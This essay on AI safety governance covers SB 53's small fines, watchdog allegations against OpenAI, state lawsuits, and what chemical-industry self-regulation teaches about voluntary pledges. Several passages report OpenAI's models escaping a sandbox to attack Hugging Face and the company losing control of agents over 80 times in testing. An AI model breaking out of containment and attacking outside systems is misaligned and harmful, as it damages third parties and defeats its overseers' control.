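The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they have done so by signing and following a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign must show it some other way. Breaking the code is therefore not an offence in itself, but a signatory that breaks it loses its easiest way to show that it obeys the Act. The code requires every signatory to assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

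The maximum fine is much smaller under SB 53 than under the EU's AI Act. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. SB 53's full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.37 million a day, so every developer subject to them takes in more in a day than the maximum fine for one violation. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly OpenAI's rate at the end of 2025, takes in that much in 26 minutes. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for the same company would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue.

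Suppose that Dogwood, the imaginary developer that intends to break its pledge, would gain $50 million by launching a model two weeks before finishing its tests. Even if it were certain to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation, it would still gain $49 million. The state could count several violations, but it would need to find fifty to cancel out the gain.

### The Midas Project's allegation

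The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The watchdog thought OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards that the company hadn't applied. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI therefore interpreted its rule in the same report that applied it to a model the company wanted to sell.

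In May OpenAI published a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers the EU code's four kinds of risk and describes tiers from 1 to 3 for measuring all of them except manipulation. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned a tier in any category, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project's second accusation rests on this omission. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

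1. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its own framework and to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of the risk assessments it made under that framework.
2. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing four categories of risk and to using tiers.
3. OpenAI published no tiers for three models, and no assessment of loss of control.
4. So either OpenAI didn't make the assessments or it didn't publish a summary of them.
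5. Either failure breaks the law.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It has a fair defence against the second premise, based on the wording of the governance framework. OpenAI committed to using tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". It promised to publish "details of these assessments", which needn't include the tiers. It also never set tiers for manipulation, so it had none to assign.

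| Category | Tiers in the governance framework | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | High and Critical |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry |
| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Only for AI that improves itself |

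The missing tiers matter little for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tier 3 for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical threshold, which OpenAI announced Astra had met, so anyone with both documents could work out the tier.

The accusation is much stronger on loss of control. OpenAI states in the governance framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. Readers can't work out that estimate from the Preparedness Framework's ratings, because that framework has no general category for the risk. OpenAI could answer that it published relevant tests, including tests in which Astra never tried to break into forbidden systems, and that the law requires only a summary. But test results aren't an estimate of risk, and this was the estimate people most needed in the year of the Hugging Face attack. The Midas Project's argument seems stronger than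 OpenAI's here, but weaker on the other three categories.

By early December no court had ruled on the accusation and California had announced no penalty, though the state was investigating OpenAI. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena over the company's incidents at the end of September and said the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older laws.

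### Deception and puffery

The federal version of these older laws, the Federal Trade Commission Act, forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission needn't prove that the company meant to deceive.

The Federal Trade Commission has for years used its power over deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though no general federal law had required them to write those policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing it to be shared. Facebook settled by accepting an order governing its conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The fine came only then because the commission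 generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

The law applies less clearly to safety promises. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may not care whether the developer tested it for knowledge of biological weapons, so a false statement about those tests might not affect the purchase. The people a weapon would hurt may never have been customers. The legal case is stronger for business customers, because some of them choose a supplier partly for its security.

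A company can also argue in its defense that its statement was puffery, a boast too vague for any reasonable person to rely on. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of its code of conduct, investors sued the company for promoting its high ethical standards. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such a code is "inherently aspirational". Courts have treated concrete statements about safety differently. When an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's claims about its safety record, including its accident rate, and a judge allowed the case to go ahead.

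OpenAI's governance framework contains both kinds of statement. The company's declaration that it is "committed to safely developing and deploying" AI is probably puffery. But the framework also states, in its list of protections against insiders, that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in an isolated environment with limited access to the outside world. An outsider, such as a court, could check this claim with the right records. Two months after OpenAI published it, the company's models got out of such an environment and attacked Hugging Face. The claim may still have been true, since models can escape from a sandbox that was in place.

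California's suit makes a similar charge. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

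The state brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). These laws have practical advantages over SB 53. Bonta can ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI and to make it give up the profits of its risky practices, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. The nuisance claim also doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised. If the state can show that the company's testing endangered the public, having published no policy would not be a defence.

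Florida had sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman in June (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). California sued only the company and the foundation that controls it. Naming an individual makes it harder for managers to use a corporate apology to avoid personal responsibility, though a court would still have to find that Altman personally did something wrong.

On 12 November, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the same California law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger their technology poses to humanity.

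The plaintiffs face a serious obstacle, because since 2004 private parties have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge. The warnings they cite raise a fair question about why someone who believes a product might kill everyone continues to build it. But if courts treat candid warnings as evidence against the people who give them, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them.

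### Whether enforcement teaches developers to promise less

If courts can enforce a specific promise but not a vague one, a developer reduces its legal risk by being vague. It could be fined for breaking a promise to test every model for six weeks, but almost certainly not for breaking a promise to do "appropriate" testing.

In 1998 an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike under California's consumer laws over statements it had made in defence of conditions at its Asian suppliers. The state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that the law could treat such statements as advertising, and Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public. Nike settled the case in 2003, and in 2005 it published a report that named hundreds of its suppliers' factories, evidently because the pressure to disclose had outlasted the fear of being sued.

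AI developers have kept publishing safety policies since SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two, one for the regulator and one of their own. Anthropic was the first to separate them. In December 2025 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which it said could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

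SB 53 wouldn't have prevented this even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, because Anthropic would only have had to publish a justification, which it did anyway. The separation between the policy and the framework would have mattered more if Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and then broken it. The state can fine a company for breaching the framework SB 53 requires, but that penalty doesn't cover the voluntary policy.

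According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal use of its models. SB 53 does little to fix this. The law lists internal use among the ten topics and requires developers to send the state a summary of its risks, normally every three months. But a framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, which a company can do without promising a result.

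OpenAI says it has two documents because the governance framework is "focused on specific regulatory obligations", while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. This is reasonable, since SB 53 doesn't apply to a model trained with too little computing power, however dangerous, and OpenAI can cover such a model with its own policy. A company might also be slower to try a new safeguard if every change to its policy created a legal duty.

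The document for the regulator is thinner in some ways, but it also covers manipulation and general loss of control, neither of which has its own category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The EU code requires signatories to address both, so here the law made OpenAI write down more than it had volunteered.

But the governance framework is less definite than the Preparedness Framework about what OpenAI will do. In August, OpenAI halted work on Astra because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model that might be at the Critical level. The governance framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, which OpenAI judges case by case, and it applies to internal use only "in some cases". SB 53 doesn't directly enforce the Preparedness Framework, including the rule that led OpenAI to halt work on Astra.

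An outsider can make this comparison for any developer with two policies by checking which one contains the promise to halt. If only the voluntary policy does, the state probably can't fine the company for breaking that promise.

The best remedy is for the law to set a minimum for these commitments. The EU code requires measurable tiers, so a signatory can't avoid a violation by deleting them. Under SB 53 alone, OpenAI could respond to the Midas Project by removing the tiers from its next framework and explaining why within 30 days. It would also help to hold companies liable for endangering people regardless of what they have published, because they would then gain less by publishing nothing. Requiring developers to treat every voluntary policy as binding would be worse, since they could stop writing them.

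### Obedience under threat of a fine

Immanuel Kant, in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), described a shopkeeper who never overcharges an inexperienced customer because honesty is good for business. His customers get a fair price, but that is no evidence that he would be honest if cheating were more profitable. A developer that follows its framework to avoid a fine is in the same position, as is Cedar with its insistent customer. Whether the developer has enacted responsibility depends on whether keeping the promise was against its interests even after accounting for the fine.

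California's fine is so small that keeping a commitment is often still good evidence of a company's sincerity. If Alder gives up $50 million to finish its tests, a possible $1 million fine explains little of the decision, so the delay remains good evidence about Alder. If the possible fine were $600 million, Dogwood would probably wait too, and observers could no longer tell which company was sincere. The larger fine would still be better, because the law is meant to get models tested rather than to reveal which companies are sincere.

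A small fine may even do harm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a modest fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The most likely explanation is that parents who had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting now felt they were paying for the extra time. Companies differ from parents, and a state's lawsuit brings bad publicity that a day-care bill doesn't. Still, an executive may find it easier to approve breaking a safety promise if they think of it as a $1 million expense rather than a breach of faith.

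Because of this, an assessor learns more from what a developer does when the law doesn't require it. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require companies to report incidents involving models too small to meet its definition. A developer that reports one promptly, before a victim or a journalist has discovered it, isn't doing so to avoid a fine. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence. The law apparently didn't require it, but according to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so it could hardly have kept the attack secret.

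## Whether public commitments help even when they are partly for show

A public commitment made partly for show still gives critics a standard to hold the company to, though critics of ethics washing often assume such a commitment is worthless or worse than none. Birch's chief executive signed a pledge that the company's budget and launch calendar can't yet meet. Signing it may make the company more likely to change the budget, but it may also satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded a law. There is evidence for both effects, mostly from older industries.

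### How talk can lead to action

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, is the best-known defence of saying more than one does. Aspirational talk is a company's public statement of an ideal that it doesn't yet live up to. Christensen and colleagues treat speech as a kind of action, as Austin does, and argue that a gap between words and conduct can prompt improvement, even if the company never closes it completely. A company that strictly followed the usual advice to practise what it preaches could announce only what it had already achieved.

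A public commitment made partly for show might still change what a developer does. For example, a developer called Birch might announce that outside experts will test every model before release. In an ordinary meeting, a new recruit who believed the announcement asks why the calendar leaves two weeks for a six-week test. The head of product would be uncomfortable telling thirty colleagues that the pledge was only for publicity, so it is easier to add a week. The next year, somebody may ask for another.

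Some managers say their companies work this way. Lisa Koep interviewed corporate social responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive told her that public statements act as a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing. This is weak evidence, because people whose job includes making such statements have a reason to think them useful.

Hypocrisy can have a similar effect in politics. Elster's *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) compares the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787 with the French assembly of 1789–91. A delegate who wants a privilege for his own region has to argue in public that it would benefit the whole country. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". It limits selfishness as well as disguising it, because listeners will see through an argument that fits the speaker's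 interests too neatly, so he has to concede something. He will also look like an opportunist if he drops the principle as soon as it turns against him. Similarly, a developer that calls for caution when a rival is about to launch can expect others to use the same argument against it before its own next release.

Speaking in public also has drawbacks. The American Constitutional Convention met in secret, and James Madison later said that delegates who had declared their opinions publicly would have felt bound to stick to them. A developer that has promised a badly designed test is under the same pressure to keep using it. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, which draws on Belgium's state reform of 2010–11, Pitseys considers the objections that publicity can obscure information, reward crowd-pleasing speeches and replace open discussion with conformity, but he still defends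 it. A safety committee could reasonably debate in private if it later publishes its decision and its reasons.

A company feels pressure to live up to its public commitments only if some audience remembers them and employees who see it falling short can quote them without losing their jobs. Backing out also has to hurt the company more than improving would.

Google's ban on AI for weapons failed on the last condition. In May 2024, six years after Google made the promise, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to stop supplying its AI to military users, citing its published principles among their reasons. *Time* reported that August that Google had done none of what they asked. The following February, the company deleted the ban, with little consequence beyond some bad publicity. OpenAI was under more pressure when it halted work on Astra in August 2026. It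 had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and officials and journalists were already watching, so ignoring its own Critical threshold would have had serious consequences for the company.

Aspirational talk can also drive away the people who would hold a company to it. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of a cosmetics company known for its sustainability, found that its high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations, which made any failure look more like hypocrisy. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that employees scrutinise such talk at first but disengage if managers keep repeating the ideal regardless. Managers can avoid this by inviting disagreement about the ideal. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but one of the team's leaders ended up resigning and publicly criticising the company. This embarrassed OpenAI,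 but it also removed someone who could have held the company to its word from inside.

The defence covers only ideals that a company presents as ideals. If Birch says it aims to have experts test every model before release by next year, critics can ask how far it has got. If it falsely says that experts already do so, people will assume the matter is settled, which relieves the pressure that aspirational talk is supposed to create. A hospital may also buy the model on that assumption.

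### Ethics as an escape from regulation

Ben Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), suspected that companies and governments like ethics because it isn't law. A government that can't or won't regulate can endorse an ethics framework, and companies can give their existing self-regulation a more attractive name. Wagner didn't conclude that all such frameworks are useless. He wanted them to:

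- involve outsiders early and regularly;
- provide for independent outside oversight;
- explain how and why decisions were made;
- contain a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them;
- not replace human rights;
- say how the commitments relate to existing law, and what happens if the two conflict.

The White House Accord of September 2026 partly meets the condition on oversight because it calls for an outside auditor, but it does badly on explaining decisions because nobody has to publish the auditor's findings. Basu says it makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

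In a 2019 article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to buy time and put off effective regulation. He was one of the 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, only four of whom, by his count, were ethicists. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous lethal weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that members from industry had pressed to remove the phrase "red lines", and that the published guidelines used only the phrase "critical concerns".

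If industry was trying to delay legislation, it got about five years. The AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of social scoring and mentions the 2019 guidelines in its preamble. It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so Metzinger's other red line is still missing. The episode fits both his accusation of delay and the more hopeful view that the guidelines prepared the way for a law.

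Experiments suggest that voluntary steps can weaken the demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The researchers reached the activists with the help of the conservation group Audubon. Their result is the most worrying, since activists might have been expected to see through a modest gesture.

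These experiments give reason to worry about joint pledges in particular. If only one developer promises to test its models, the others still look like a problem for legislators to address, but if all of them sign the same weak text on the same day, the problem seems to have gone away. However, the experiments measure people's reaction to an announcement, and people may want a law more once they learn that companies have broken their word.

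Voluntary steps could instead increase support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), which examines practices such as selling only cage-free eggs, sets out the hypothesis that a company's action does this by alerting people to an issue. A safety framework that mentions biological weapons could easily have this effect, because readers learn from it that the developer itself thinks its models might help somebody make one.

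Delay may be a bigger danger than having no law at all. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* formally models how companies can regulate themselves under pressure from activists, who may organise boycotts. This saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Without an active regulator, the activists benefit from this arrangement and the companies lose. With one, companies regulate themselves to head off public regulation, and they benefit while the activists lose. How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the danger grows, and AI models changed a great deal in the two years between the White House pledges and SB 53.

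### The chemical industry's experience

The best-studied precedent for AI developers' pledges is Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy, and AI fits that description fairly well today.

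The Chemical Manufacturers Association started the programme in October 1989 and required all its members to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes prescribed activities and left the results to each company. They required an "ongoing reduction of wastes", for example, but a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year, without any outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for failing. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

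King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members over the years 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions of 246 toxic chemicals that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had reported to the federal government. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The study worked as follows:

1. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
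2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year.
3. They subtracted this from what the plant actually emitted. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than expected.
4. They averaged the results for each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. After 1990 members cleaned up more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That test can detect an effect only through companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have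 made them look dirtier at the start. It is safer to conclude that membership didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of activists and others to non-members. If so, it had some effect on pollution while shielding the companies that had made the promise from scrutiny. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

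Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses the standard reasons why industry self-regulation programmes disappoint. In adverse selection, the companies with the most to hide join to avoid scrutiny. In moral hazard, members neglect the work once they have the reputation that comes with joining. Free riders don't join but still benefit if the industry's reputation recovers.

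In two later studies, both from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members. Membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI developers likewise have their own reasons to keep promises about securing their systems, but they need outside pressure to keep promises that protect strangers, such as a promise to hold back a model that could help somebody attack a city.

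Responsible Care grew stricter. By 2002 the industry could point critics to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, found the programme's development remarkable, even if it had begun as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation". According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in the improvement. He also writes that more successful programmes share pressure from activists or the threat of a law, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules.

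This is perhaps the best evidence for the optimists, since a programme that was partly for show became more serious after outsiders documented how little it was achieving. But they could do so only because Congress had passed a law in 1986 requiring plants to report their emissions. King and Lenox doubt that anyone could do a similar study in many other industries.

### Watching companies and threatening them

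American nuclear power companies also regulate themselves, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged their programme highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox suggest it may have done better than Responsible Care partly because it involved fewer companies, they competed less with one another, and a federal regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a company, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

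Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and asked which of those that had committed to regulate themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through.

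Short and Toffel explain why surveillance helps and threats don't by pointing to the moral motives for self-regulation, which some kinds of enforcement support and others weaken. A simpler explanation is that threats bring in companies that never wanted to regulate themselves, which lowers the average sincerity of those that sign. Neither explanation conflicts with King's view that successful programmes need the threat of a law, because a regulator that inspects everybody is different from a threat that gets one reluctant company to sign.

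The result on past conduct is the easiest for an assessor of AI developers to use. xAI missed its own deadline for revising its safety framework in 2025 and signed the Accord a year later. An assessor who has time to check only one signatory should probably choose xAI. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

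Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe as regulators measure a year's emissions. A chemical company that neglected its promise released more poison every year, and King and Lenox could count it. A developer that neglects its promise may see nothing go wrong until a model is capable enough to do great harm, so the people who could demand an improvement will get fewer warnings. Late improvement also does less good in AI, because tests that start after a disaster can't prevent it, while a company can still clean up its river five years after promising to.

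In other ways AI is a more promising case. Only six companies signed the Accord, compared with about 180 members of the chemical association, so outsiders can watch each of them closely. Their researchers are also hard to replace and can take their knowledge to a competitor, so it is riskier for the companies to ignore them than to ignore most factory workers.

The biggest difference is that AI pledges also served as drafts for statutes. Three months after the first White House pledges, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California then built SB 53 on the companies' voluntary frameworks, so the pledges did not prevent regulation altogether.

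But the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues concern demand for stricter rules, so their findings are compatible with a weak law. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and allowed the state to sue developers over catastrophic harm. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires no outside audits and largely lets each developer write its own rules. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, not that voluntary pledges were enough, so there is no proof that the pledges weakened the law. Still, a legislature that starts from what companies have already agreed to do is unlikely to ask for much more. Starting there saves time, but the law may then leave out whatever the companies left out.

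### Ethics bashing and the critics' own share

Some critics of ethics washing see companies using moral language as publicity and wrongly conclude that ethics is only publicity, and that serious people should talk about law and power instead. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that these critics, like the companies they attack, treat moral reasoning as a mere tool. People also need moral reasoning to decide what a law should require, or whether a company should build a product at all.

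A company's publicity is also a poor guide to what its staff think about. OpenAI's website rarely mentions ethics, but Wilfley and colleagues found "ethics" or a related word in 31 of 180 OpenAI research publications (17%), though most used such words sparingly. This suggests that a critic who reads only the press releases will underestimate how many potential allies work inside the company, but it doesn't show that the research changed any product.

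Blanket cynicism can weaken commitments. If everybody had assumed from the start that Google's weapons ban was empty, nobody could have accused Google of betraying it. A developer that gets no credit for keeping a promise and no blame for dropping one has little reason to keep its promises. The race to the top depends on the same credit and blame.

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt directs a related criticism at the public. He coined the term "us-washing" for condemning AI in a way that makes us look innocent. He compares it to scapegoating, in which a community loads its faults onto an animal. He once saw a notice on the back of a station cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change. He thinks people who had already made smiling a routine of customer service shouldn't be surprised that they went on to invent chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved. He holds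 consumers responsible too, because they enjoy the results.

Harcourt's argument is about treating people as instruments, but it also applies to safety pledges. Some customers left Anthropic over its biology filters. Governments relied on pledges for years when they could have passed laws, and a legislator who praised a pledge in 2023 and never asked for a progress report bears some of the blame if the company broke it. But shared responsibility needn't be equal, since the company that made the promise can see unpublished test results that its customers can't. Harcourt's argument gives critics good reason to examine their own conduct, but it does little to excuse a developer that breaks its word.

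### When talk replaces action

A partly insincere commitment is most likely to lead to action if it is specific enough to quote, if outsiders can measure what the company does next, and if deleting it would hurt the company more than keeping it. It is most likely to replace action if a whole industry signs a modest commitment, each company grades itself, and legislators treat the signing as sufficient. The Accord is closer to the second description, although its outside audits could change that if companies published the findings.

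An observer can learn a lot from how a developer responds when a legislator proposes to make the developer's promise compulsory. A company that intends to keep the promise anyway loses little from such a law, and gains something because its rivals must keep it too. A company that cites its pledge as proof that no law is needed is using ethics to escape regulation, as Wagner described. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it and asked for a stronger version only after its models had attacked Hugging Face.

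This test can mislead if it considers only whether a company supports a bill. A developer may have good reasons to oppose a badly drafted bill. It may also back a weak bill to block a stronger one, and Nathan Calvin feared that Anthropic's draft would have this effect by overriding state laws. It is better to compare what the bill requires with what the developer has promised. A developer that has promised to halt dangerous models but will support only a duty to publish reports is asking for a law that requires less than it says it requires of itself.
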